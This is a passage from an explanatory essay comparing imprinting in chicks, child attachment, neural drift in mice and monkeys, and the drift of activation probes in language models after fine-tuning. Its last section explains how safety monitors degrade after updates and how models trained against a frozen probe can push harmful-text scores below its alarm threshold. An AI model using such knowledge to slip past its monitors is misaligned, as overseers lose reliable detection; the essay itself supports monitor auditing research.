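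A bird can also become attached to something more abstract than the experimenter intended. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes ducklings that spent about half an hour with a two-part object. If the parts matched, the ducklings later preferred other matching pairs, including pairs they had never seen. Testing them only with the original object wouldn't have revealed this.

### What opens and closes the sensitive period

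In 1935 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz reported that greylag goslings would follow a human keeper, while newly hatched curlews would not. He thought imprinting could happen only during a short period early in life and that nothing could undo it. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, reviewed the next half-century of experiments and concluded that neither claim holds in its strict form.

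Estimates of the sensitive period vary widely. In one much-cited experiment, ducklings' responses to a new object increased until about 15 hours after hatching and had almost disappeared by 30 hours. Other experimenters got chicks to start following an object they could both see and hear as late as ten days after hatching. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* gives the usual period for chicks as 24 to 48 hours, with a few more days if no suitable object appears. Ducklings raised in diffuse light, with no patterns to look at, also remain responsive for longer.

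One reason for this variation is that imprinting helps to end its own sensitive period. Once a bird is attached to one object, it avoids new ones and so has little chance to become attached to them. If an experimenter keeps it close to a new object, its fear wears off and it can imprint again. Bolhuis reports a suggestion by the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn that birds can still form a memory of a new object, but that the link between that memory and the system controlling approach may become harder to form. In Byrnes's terms, the world-model would go on learning while the assessor became resistant to change.

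The thyroid hormone T3 also affects the timing. Its level in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and rises again when the chick imprints. Drugs that block the enzyme producing T3 prevent imprinting, while extra T3 extends the sensitive period by several days and can reopen it after it has closed. Chicks four to six days old usually can't imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can about 30 minutes after an injection of T3. According to McCabe, added hormone doesn't extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching.

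Receptors for GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, are also involved. Drugs that blocked GABA-B receptors or stimulated GABA-A receptors suppressed imprinting on the first day. Drugs with the opposite effects on these receptors extended the sensitive period when experimenters gave them on the fourth day.

Imprinting on one object makes a chick avoid others, but it also makes it easier for the chick to imprint on a second object, as does injected T3. In chicks, the end of the sensitive period looks more like a temporary state that experience and hormones can change, at least for the first week or so, than the lifelong freeze that Byrnes imagined.

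### Reversing a first attachment

Experimenters have tried to replace a bird's first attachment by taking away the original object and leaving the bird with another. In the studies Bolhuis reviews, the results depend heavily on the objects used.

| First object | Second object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured ball, 3 days | Ball of another colour, 3 days | The preference reversed |
| Toy windmill, 2 days | Moving cup, 3 days | The chicks became attached to the cup |
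| Live hen, 2 days | Moving cup, 3 days | The chicks did not become attached to the cup |
| Live hen, 3 days | Another live hen, 3 days | The preference reversed |
| Another chick or a guinea pig, 3 weeks | The other of the two | The preference weakened but did not reverse |

Chicks transferred their preference from one hen to another, and lost their preference for the first hen after four hours away from her. The experiment with the hen and the cup had seemed to show that attachment to a real mother is permanent, but the cup may have failed because chicks have an inborn bias towards anything with a head and neck. The bias isn't specific to hens, since chicks are equally attracted to a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat.

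This bias can change a chick's behaviour without any change in what it has learned. Bolhuis and others trained day-old chicks on a red box or a stuffed jungle fowl and tested them two hours and 24 hours later. Control chicks saw only white light. In symbols that are not theirs, the preference for the fowl at time t was

p(t) = b(t) + k

where b is the preference of the control chicks and k is the effect of training, positive for chicks trained on the fowl and negative for those trained on the box. Over the day, k stayed about the same but b increased. The chicks trained on the box moved towards the fowl even though the effect of their training hadn't faded. If the experimenters had tested only those chicks, they might have concluded that the chicks were forgetting.

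An early preference can also return after being reversed. When experimenters repeated the coloured-ball experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the chicks again preferred the first ball. The chicks may have forgotten both balls and simply liked that colour better. Bolhuis and Bateson tested this by showing chicks two very different objects, in both orders. After three days with one object, three with the other and three with both together, the chicks preferred whichever they had met first. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks ended with no clear preference.

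Bateson explained the return with a model in which the bird can remember many objects but has little room for them in the system that controls its behaviour. The first object takes up part of that system. If the bird stops seeing it, the object's link to the system weakens but can recover with use. In a later computer version of the model, links strengthen four times as fast as they weaken.

An experiment provided a rough check on this number. All the chicks spent 120 minutes with object A, and some then spent 180 minutes with object B. The time with B reduced their preference for A over a third object that none of the chicks had seen, presumably because the links to A had weakened. Their preference for A over B fell further, because links to B had also formed. Comparing the two reductions gave a ratio of 4.3 to 1. McCabe notes that this estimate requires many assumptions.

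### How longer exposure affects stability

In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) followed 128 chicks for six days each to see how their preferences changed from day to day. Each chick lived alone between two computer screens that displayed moving shapes, while software tracked how long it stayed near each screen. The researchers measured preference as the time a chick spent near the first shape, as a percentage of its time near both.

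Sixteen chicks spent one day, or 14 hours of light, with a blue cube. Over the next five days they spent 62% of their time near it when the alternative was a green hourglass. Another 16 chicks, exposed to the hourglass first, spent 65% of their time near it on the first day of testing but only 52% two days later, which is close to no preference. Chicks exposed to either shape for three days spent an average of 69% of their time near it, with no significant change over three days of testing. The effect size was 1.16, so the average preference was more than one standard deviation above 50%.

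The tests themselves may have weakened the attachment to the hourglass. They lasted about 12 hours a day, and the chicks could also see the blue cube the whole time, which chicks tend to find more attractive. Lemaire and colleagues suggest that the chicks were starting to imprint on the cube. The decline therefore doesn't show how fast the preference would have faded without the tests.

In another experiment, chicks spent one day with the cube or the hourglass, then two days with a pink cylinder. When they could choose between their first and second objects, they spent an average of 63% of their time near the cylinder, but only ten of the 31 chicks reliably preferred it. Three preferred their first object and 18 had no reliable preference.

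Replacing the first object didn't necessarily erase the memory of it. Another group of chicks started with the cube and then spent two days with the cylinder. Given a choice between the cube and the unfamiliar hourglass, they spent 83% of their time near the cube. An inborn liking for blue explains part of this, but chicks that had started with the hourglass spent only 58% of their time near the cube. The 25-point difference suggests that the first day still affected the chicks' preferences.

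### What happens in the chick's brain

Much of the memory depends on a small area of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. Chicks without it can't imprint on an artificial object. Experimenters have also created a preference by sending electrical pulses into the IMM, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate as the pulses they had received. The same stimulation in two visual areas had no such effect.

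The number of IMM neurons that respond to the training object rises in the first few hours, falls almost to its original level by about eight hours, and then climbs to roughly three times that level by 24 hours. So the memory doesn't simply grow stronger in a fixed set of neurons. McCabe points out that this pattern doesn't fit the common theory that a memory forms as connected neurons steadily strengthen their links.

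Whether the memory settles seems to depend on when the chicks sleep. After two hours of training, one group rested in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour, then spent six hours in a running wheel that turned briefly every half-hour to disturb their sleep. Another group had the disturbance first and rested afterwards. Both groups had the same opportunity to sleep overall, but the chicks that rested first had a mean score of 84.8, against 56.2 for the others. Neurons in the group that rested first roughly doubled their response to the training object, while in the other group the response fell back. In a second experiment, chicks that received weak electrical stimulation during the disturbance scored about 73, compared with 64 for chicks that didn't.

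Meanwhile, the memory becomes available outside the IMM. Damaging the IMM within three hours of training disrupts the preference, but a second system begins to work four to six hours after training. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* reports that by 26 hours this system can sustain recall without the IMM. The system forms only if the right side of the IMM is intact. Researchers haven't located the system, but they have inferred from the effects of damage that it lets the chick group different views together.

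Later experience also affects the neurons. Chicks that spent nine hours with other chicks after training had a weaker preference for the object they were trained on. Neurons in the left IMM responded to that object less, while those in the right IMM responded more. Recording from only one side would have given a misleading picture of what had happened to the memory.

### Is the bird's readout frozen?

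A readout tied to particular IMM neurons would be unlikely to last the first day, because the neurons that respond keep changing. But chicks that sleep normally keep their preference, so something must compensate for these changes. The readout may go on learning, it may use some feature of the activity that stays the same, or it may switch to the second memory system. The recordings come from the area that stores the memory, not from the pathway that controls approach, so they can't show which of these happens.

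Experiments on bird learning give some support to Byrnes's idea of an innate detector that trains an assessor. Ducklings at first made distress calls when they saw a motionless object, but not when they saw it moving. After spending time with the moving object, they stopped calling even when it stood still. Movement could be the ground-truth signal from which the duckling learns to recognise the object's colour and shape. However, birds also imprint on objects that never move, so movement can't be the only signal.

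Another experiment tested for blocking, in which something already learned prevents an animal from learning about something new. The assessor's learning rule predicts blocking because once a yellow cylinder produces the right output, no error remains from which to learn about a blue cylinder beside it. Chicks spent six days with two yellow or two red cylinders, then seven days with one yellow and one blue. Those that started with yellow became less attached to the blue cylinder than those that started with red. But they may have just paid less attention to the blue cylinder, and Bolhuis thinks other explanations still need testing.

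If movement is the training signal, ordinary conditioning also predicts that an attachment should fade when the object keeps appearing without moving, but the evidence doesn't support this. A frozen assessor would explain why, since it would have stopped learning from missing movement, but a permanently frozen one can't explain why chicks later transfer their preference to another ball or hen. The evidence fits better with an assessor that usually resists change, starts learning again after long exposure to something new, and keeps a trace of its first attachment.

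This conclusion applies mainly to chicks and ducklings over days or weeks. McCabe says that with enough exposure, imprinting can influence behaviour at least until the start of adulthood. That influence could last even if the readout changed. Goslings may differ from chicks.

### Attachment in children

Psychologists usually measure a young child's attachment with the Strange Situation. A parent and a child of about one year enter an unfamiliar playroom, a stranger joins them, and the parent leaves and returns twice. Observers watch the reunions most closely. A secure child typically goes to the parent for comfort and then starts playing again. An insecure child may ignore the parent, or cling to them angrily without calming down. The procedure measures the child's relationship with that one parent, so a child can be secure with one parent and insecure with the other.

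Older children need other methods. *Twenty Years of Attachment Research With the Friends and Family Interview* (Muzi, Steele and Pace, 2026) pooled 32 studies of an interview for middle childhood and adolescence, covering 2,867 participants. Insecure attachment was more common in at-risk groups than in community samples, but three clinical groups with anxiety disorders were mostly classified as secure. *The Interpersonal Antecedents of Attachment Security in Early Adulthood* (Blake, Scott and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire about confidence in oneself and others, which 3,648 people answered at the age of 21. The questionnaire measures a general style, so if someone was secure with her mother at one and lacks confidence in people at 21, her attachment to her mother may not have changed.

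Attachment to parents is very stable after age six and moderately to highly stable in early adulthood, according to the research summarised in *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment*. It can change during stressful periods and transitions.

Stability over a few years can have two different causes. Each year's attachment may depend only on the year before, or there may also be a lasting component from early life. Suppose that the correlation from one year to the next is 0.9. If each year depends only on the last, the correlation after n years is

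r(n) = 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.59 after five years and 0.21 after 15. If a lasting component accounts for 30% of the differences between children and only the remainder decays in this way, the correlation is

r(n) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.71 after five years and 0.44 after 15. The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers need measurements over long intervals. After one year, the two correlations are only 0.03 apart.

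Even a high correlation between attachment measures taken 15 years apart wouldn't prove that an early attachment had become fixed. Most children keep the same parents, who go on treating them in similar ways. A child who relearned her attachment from scratch every year could therefore appear just as stable as one who never changed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to study children whose care changes.

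Parenting programmes provide a mild test of this kind. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* describes a meta-analysis of 12 studies that found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations on the relationship between child and caregiver. A larger review, of 70 studies, found an effect of 0.20 on infant security. If security followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.20 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effects may be small because attachment resists change, or because a short programme doesn't change a parent's behaviour much.

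### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Researchers in Romania studied a much larger change in care. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that, beginning in 2001, they recruited 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest, where each caregiver had about 12 children. The children were six to 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to trained foster families and which would remain in institutional care. They also recruited 72 children of similar age who lived with their own families.

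The Bucharest project is unusually informative because it assigned places in foster care at random. In ordinary fostering, healthier or more sociable children may find families sooner, and a researcher could mistake their advantages for effects of family life. The researchers assessed attachment at 42 months, using a version of the Strange Situation for preschool children.

They also looked for symptoms of two attachment disorders that occur mainly after severe neglect or abuse. Children with inhibited symptoms rarely seek or accept comfort from a caregiver. Children with disinhibited symptoms approach strangers too readily, and may go off with one. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that when care improved, inhibited symptoms decreased faster than disinhibited symptoms. Disinhibited symptoms decreased more in children who were placed earlier. In some other studies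 of fostered and adopted children, disinhibited symptoms persisted, but a more recent study found that both kinds tend to decrease after a child joins a family.

The improvement in the inhibited symptoms suggests that early neglect hadn't permanently prevented these children from turning to a caregiver. The disinhibited symptoms, which involve how the children treated strangers, changed more slowly. A child may therefore form a new bond with a foster mother while an older, more general way of behaving towards strangers persists. A researcher who tested only the new bond could miss this older behavior.

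The age effect is harder to interpret than the effect of foster care. The lottery randomized which children got a foster family, but not how old they were at the time. A child placed at 12 months had also spent less time in an institution than one placed at 30 months, so the benefit of early placement could come from a sensitive period, less total neglect, or both. The results can't be used to identify an age at which attachment becomes fixed.

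The difference between the groups also narrowed over time, because the researchers didn't interfere with later decisions about where children lived. At about age 12, many of those originally assigned to institutional care were living with some kind of family. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. Later follow-ups therefore compare children assigned to families early with others who often joined one later.

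The researchers followed the children until they were 16. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that those assigned to foster care were less irritable at that age. This is evidence that better early care can have lasting benefits, but irritability doesn't measure a bond with anyone.

### From bonds to concern for others

*The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* used two large long-term studies to test whether a secure early bond predicts how children later get on with other people. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the results. Early security was associated with later social and emotional outcomes about as strongly as earlier meta-analyses had found, but the association weakened after the researchers adjusted for differences in the families' backgrounds.

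Social competence is also different from compassion, since a charming and popular person may not care about anyone else's suffering. None of the studies described here measured whether people's concern for strangers persists from childhood. Byrnes's compassion circuit would have to respond to anyone the agent recognised as a person, including strangers. Imprinting, by contrast, narrows a chick's interest to one individual and teaches the chick to avoid the rest.

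## Brain recordings: fixed decoders and changing neural codes

The chick recordings covered about a day, but in mice neuroscientists can follow the same neurons for a month, long enough to test whether a decoder trained at the start still works at the end. The test resembles auditing an AI with a probe. A researcher records many neurons while an animal does something familiar, and trains a decoder, usually a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to work out what the animal is seeing or doing. Weeks later, she applies the decoder to new recordings without retraining it. If it does badly, she trains a second decoder on the new recordings. If the second decoder succeeds, the information is still there but has changed its form. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift when the animal's behaviour stays the same.

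### A learned task in the parietal cortex

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. A white or black pattern on the walls at the start indicated which way to turn for a reward. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers imaged their posterior parietal cortex almost daily for up to a month, using a fluorescent signal that brightens when a neuron fires. This area matters for the task. When the researchers suppressed it in other mice, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance.

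On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons each distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance. Only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers identified them. After about 20 days, a neuron with a clear relationship to the task was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. The mice kept performing almost perfectly, even on the first few trials of each day, so they weren't forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

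A decoder trained on one day became less accurate as more time passed, but it stayed above chance for the weeks that Driscoll and colleagues examined, and decoders that used more neurons did better. Most of the neurons that changed had gained or lost a preference, and only about 5% had switched their preference from one kind of trial to the other. A neuron that loses its preference only weakens the decoder's weighted sum, while one that switches its preference pushes the sum towards the wrong answer.

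Telling left from right is an easy test, however. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed data from four of the mice to decode their position, speed and heading. When tested on the day it was trained, a decoder misjudged a mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze by about 47 cm on average, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Errors grew with the time between training and testing. Rule and colleagues concluded that drift would eventually ruin any readout with fixed weights.

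A single decoder fitted to all the days together did only slightly worse than a fresh decoder for each day. But fitting it requires recordings from the later days, which an auditor doesn't have when she builds her probe. Choosing the most reliable neurons in advance wouldn't solve the problem either, because reliable neurons often dropped out or changed later. No more than 1% of neurons stayed among the most useful 10% throughout.

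A decoder that kept learning did better. Rule and colleagues updated its weights after each prediction, using essentially the same correction rule as Byrnes's assessor. In a mouse followed for 12 days, changing the weights by about 10% a day kept the error within 3% of the error of the decoder fitted to all the days. Simulated drift that was equally large but random in direction would have required changes of 93% a day, so the real drift must have had some structure that made it easier to follow. This is encouraging for assessors that learn from ground truth, but an assessor for contempt would receive far fewer corrections than this decoder, which received the mouse's true position several times a second.

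### Odours in the piriform cortex

Drift was more damaging in the piriform cortex, which receives signals about smells from the olfactory bulb. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented fine electrode probes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days. Every eight days they presented several neutral odours seven times each, and the mice simply smelled them.

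Within a single day, the neurons' responses to each odour were almost identical (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). R² fell to 0.52 after eight days, 0.31 after 16 and 0.08 after 32. A decoder using the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of odours on the first day and 33% on the last. Guessing would have identified 25%. Training the decoder on data from several earlier days combined didn't help.

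The researchers also measured the angle between the patterns of activity that an odour produced on different days. It grew by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 degrees a day, roughly five to six times as fast as the rotating arrow in the theory section. The angle grew fastest at the start, then levelled off near 90 degrees, where the old and new patterns had almost nothing in common. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe's accuracy will fall slowly at first.

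Frequent exposure slowed the drift. When mice smelled a set of odours every day, the patterns for those odours turned by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. This difference helps to rule out a technical failure, because if the electrodes had stopped recording from the same neurons, familiar and unfamiliar odours should have seemed to drift equally fast. The effect did not last once daily exposure stopped. In another experiment, mice smelled the odours daily for 16 days and then only every eight days. After the change, familiar and unfamiliar odours both drifted at 1.0 degree a day.

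*Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that neurons in the bulb respond to odours in a relatively stable way over months, so the piriform cortex seems to drift even though its input from the bulb doesn't change much. The rate of drift can also depend on the stimulus. In the mouse visual cortex, according to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably. A single drift rate for a whole AI agent could therefore be misleading if, for example, its concept of a face stayed stable while its concept of contempt changed.

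### Stable patterns and brain-computer interfaces

Activity across a population of neurons can keep the same structure even when recordings from single electrodes change greatly. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) recorded from six monkeys that moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets. Some of the recordings spanned two years.

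Neurons in the motor cortex tend to rise and fall together, so Gallego and colleagues could summarise about a hundred of them with ten shared patterns. They then looked for a linear map that would make the patterns from a later day match those from the first day as closely as possible. This is a form of realignment. If z is the later day's activity expressed in the shared patterns, M is the map and D is the original decoder, the estimated movement is

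v = D M z

The researchers refit M for each later day but never changed D. In one monkey, the similarity between days was 0.38 before alignment and 0.93 after it, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two parts of the same day. With alignment, old decoders predicted hand movements almost as well as new ones, even across two years.

This doesn't show that the monkeys' neurons drifted, because implanted electrodes pick up different neurons over time, and Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change in their recordings to this turnover. They showed that different samples of neurons reveal the same underlying patterns. The neurons may have been fairly stable, since Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022) followed single neurons in rats for weeks and found that their activity during practised movements changed little (*Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*).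 Earlier studies of the motor cortex disagreed, partly because measurement noise can make a steady neuron look changeable (*Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*).

In a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb, both drift and electrode turnover can make the decoder less accurate. Alignment can correct for this by refitting the map while keeping the decoder. How often that is necessary depends on how fast the signals change and how much error the user can tolerate. In one of Gallego's monkeys, a fixed decoder of the raw recordings was already clearly worse than an aligned one after 16 days. Designers routinely recalibrate decoders while people are using them, as Rule and O'Leary (2022) note in *Self-healing codes*. The user's brain can also adapt to the device. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of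 a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, found that the neural activity used to control an artificial device became stable with practice and resisted interference from other learning.

This kind of alignment needs matching moments from both days, such as reaches to the same target. An auditor could realign an old probe by presenting the same test situations again, but she would be assuming that the agent still understood them in the same way, which is part of what she wants to check. Alignment also works best when behaviour is uniform. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* applied alignment between different animals and found closer matches among monkeys than among mice, whose movements varied more.

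### How a readout could repair itself

Brains rarely receive matching trials from an engineer. Rule and O'Leary used simulations to study whether a readout could follow a drifting code without an outside signal giving the right answer.

Suppose a readout cell should fire when a mouse reaches a certain corner, and ten of its inputs fire there, each contributing 1. Two of them drift and start firing elsewhere. The readout now receives 8 at the corner and perhaps 1 at each of the other places, so it still responds mainly to the corner, but more weakly. Two other neurons that used to fire elsewhere have started firing at the corner. Because they are active when the readout is active, a learning rule that strengthens connections between cells active at the same time will strengthen their connections to the readout and bring the total back to 10. If nine of the ten inputs had moved before the readout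 could adjust, the readout would receive no more input at the corner than anywhere else, and the learning rule would have no stronger response there to build on.

In the simulations, each readout cell has a target for how much its firing should vary as the animal moves around. Drift reduces this variation, and the shortfall, δ, turns learning on. Leaving out a small decay term, the weights change in proportion to

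Δw ∝ δ (⟨x y⟩ − w)

where x is the activity of the inputs, y is the activity of the readout and ⟨x y⟩ is the average of their product. Inputs that fire together with the readout gain weight. As the variation returns to its target, δ approaches zero and the learning stops. Simply making the cell more sensitive also works for small changes, but once most of the inputs have changed, the cell starts responding to a random new location.

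Rule and O'Leary changed the preferred locations of 100 input neurons, one neuron at a time, 200 times in all. The self-correcting readout kept its original preference even though the code had turned over completely twice. Over longer periods it failed, because the learning rule favours whichever locations produce the most variation in the inputs. Making a group of readout cells compete kept their preferences diverse, but cells could still swap preferences with each other.

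The most durable version added an internal model, a set of connections through which the readout cells predict one another's activity. The cells learn these connections before the drift begins and then keep them fixed. If one cell starts to respond in the wrong place, predictions from the others correct it. This version kept the readouts stable in a simulation long enough for the inputs to reorganise about ten times.

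An AI designer could try something similar with several assessors. Assessors for insult, praise and friendship should be related in some regular ways, and a sudden change in those relationships would suggest that one assessor had gone wrong. But the method works only if many inputs carry the same information, so that enough stay correct while others change. The drift must also be slow compared with the corrections, the relationships between the things represented must stay the same, and the internal model must not drift.

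These conditions can fail. If neither practice nor replay reactivates the internal model for a long time, the drift becomes too large to correct, as with the rarely used concepts in the theory section. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal could lose an unpractised association in a similar way. The relationships between patterns may also be too unstable in the piriform cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between odours' patterns changed over time. The odours they used were chemically very different, though, and the similarities might have been more stable for related odours.

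The readouts can also all go wrong together. On a circular track, the whole code can slowly rotate, shifting every readout cell by the same amount. Neighbouring cells remain neighbours and still predict one another correctly, but each now responds to the wrong place. This problem doesn't arise in a T-shaped maze, which lacks the circle's rotational symmetry. In an AI, an internal check could similarly miss any change that left the relationships among its assessors intact, and only comparison with the outside world would reveal it.

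The simulations show that such a mechanism could work, but they don't show that brains use it. Rule and O'Leary also leave open how the internal model is first learned and how an animal could update it when the world itself changes.

### Why codes drift

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes four recent proposals for why neural codes change. Noisy learning may move a network among arrangements that work equally well. A network may keep simplifying its code, using fewer active neurons, long after its performance has stopped improving. Storing new memories may gradually overwrite the connections that support old patterns. Or connections may fluctuate at random while learning compensates for the damage. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a detailed simulation to examine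 whether changes in the code for smells could involve the new neurons that the olfactory bulb gains throughout life.

Some of these causes may not apply to AI. The weights of a digital network don't fluctuate unless a program changes them, so an agent could avoid biological wear. But it could still move between equivalent solutions, simplify its code or overwrite old connections whenever it learned. In a University of Cambridge press release, *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain’s ‘inner learning’*, O'Leary suggested that drift may arise from continual learning itself.

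Driscoll and colleagues tested whether drift speeds up when an animal learns something new, as it should if learning is the main cause. They taught two of their mice two more wall patterns. Neural activity changed more within each session, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same. The neurons that responded to the new patterns tended to be ones that had recently responded to the old patterns. The experiment used only two mice and added little to a familiar task, so it doesn't rule out faster drift after more extensive learning. But it suggests that an auditor shouldn't estimate drift only from how many new things an agent has learned.

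### Drift in a learned fear

One of Schoonover's experiments comes closer to testing an attachment. Five mice received a foot shock with one odour, eight times in a single session, and smelled another odour without a shock. From the next day until the end of the experiment, they retreated into a virtual burrow when they smelled the odour paired with the shock, but not when they smelled the others. This response lasted even though the pattern for that odour in the piriform cortex drifted by about 1.2 degrees a day, which wasn't significantly different from the rate for neutral odours.

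The mice's own readout may have followed the changing pattern, or the fear may have depended on a steadier pathway outside the piriform cortex. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a researcher who saw only the failing decoder might have wrongly concluded that the mice no longer associated the odour with danger.

An outdated probe could raise the same false alarm about an AI's social reward. Brain activity often changes without a change in behaviour, so changed activity alone doesn't show that the reward is now attached to something else. But an auditor can't use brain studies to estimate how likely a harmless explanation is, because researchers looking for drift deliberately choose tasks in which behaviour stays the same.

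## Language-model experiments: what further training does to probes and to dispositions

Language models allow a cleaner test of an old readout than brains do. A researcher can copy a model, train one copy further and run the same text through both. At each stage of processing, a model's internal state is a list of a few thousand numbers, and she can record all of them in both copies. With a brain, she would have to check whether each electrode was still recording the same neuron.

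None of the models in these experiments has a fixed social reward, so none has an attachment that could fail. But their probes work the same way as an auditor's probe and, like an assessor, are trained to read activity that may later change. If a frozen probe stops detecting a concept, a frozen assessor reading the same activity would probably stop detecting it too. We can learn much less from these models about an assessor that keeps learning, or about what an agent would do once its reward misfired. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on examples a developer has chosen) in place of learning from experience.

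### How often old probes fail

Developers already use probes to watch deployed models for misuse, and they may update a model without retraining its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested what happens then by training probes on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and keeping the probes fixed while updating the models. One set of probes detected harmful requests, another detected high-stakes situations, and a third detected personal information such as names and addresses. A fourth separated unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe, such as asking how to kill a computer program.

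Five of the twelve updates were forms of compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, to teach the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information from text. Duan probed the models at six depths and trained five versions of every probe, which gave 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, probe, update and depth.

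Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells with a large drop | Cells below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, all five forms | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
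| LoRA, added weights kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on an already compressed model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging the added weights or keeping them separate made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the developer ran the model. Compression, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to leave a model's answers unchanged, and it seems to leave the internal states mostly unchanged too. In a smaller test of 12 cells, probes that read a model's response lost 0.08, compared with 0.03 for probes that read only the prompt.

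The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cells. The rate was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for the unsafe requests in the last set. These rates include compression, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore have been between 82% and 86% for personal information and between 8% and 12% for the most stable probes.

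Duan suggests that detection of personal information is fragile because it depends on small details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handled personal information. It's hard to say how fragile detection of contempt would be, because contempt is a subtle distinction but doesn't depend on a particular string of characters as a phone number does.

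A concept that is stable under one update may not be stable under another, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a list of concepts that were stable in somebody else's experiment. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on the same collection of unsafe and unsafe-sounding requests that had given Duan the most stable results, then fine-tuned models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. In the larger model, which Duan had also used, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.08, which is a large drop or very close to one.

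Longer training can do more damage to probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes for small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. We can't use this result to set an expiry date for an audit, because a training step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days of use. The models were also still in training, so their internal states may have been changing much faster than a finished model's would. But the result shows that a probe can lose almost all its accuracy, not just a few points.

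Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used facts available in advance, such as the kind of update, the probe's depth in the network and how clearly the probe had separated the two classes. For a family of updates it had never seen, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple method, which used average losses from past tests. For a model it had never seen, its advantage nearly disappeared, at 0.67 against 0.64. That isn't surprising with only two models to learn from, but an auditor of an agent with a new architecture would be in the same situation.

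### Failures that AUC can miss

AUC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. Suppose a probe gives harmful passages a score of about 2 and harmless ones about −2, and an alarm sounds for any score above 0. If the model then changes so that every score falls by 3, harmful passages score about −1 and harmless ones about −5. The AUC is still 1 because harmful passages still score higher than harmless ones, but the alarm never sounds because every score is now below 0.

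*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that trained models to lower the score of a frozen probe for harmful text. The models' internal states for harmful and harmless text shifted in the same direction. The average score for harmful text fell below the threshold, and the probe stopped flagging it, although the two sets of states remained easy to separate. An assessor could fail in the same way. An insult might still produce a higher output than a compliment, but if both outputs had fallen, neither might be high enough to trigger the reward.

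A probe's AUC can also change little while its performance at a strict threshold drops more. Duan's probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. An auditor should test her probe at the threshold she plans to use.

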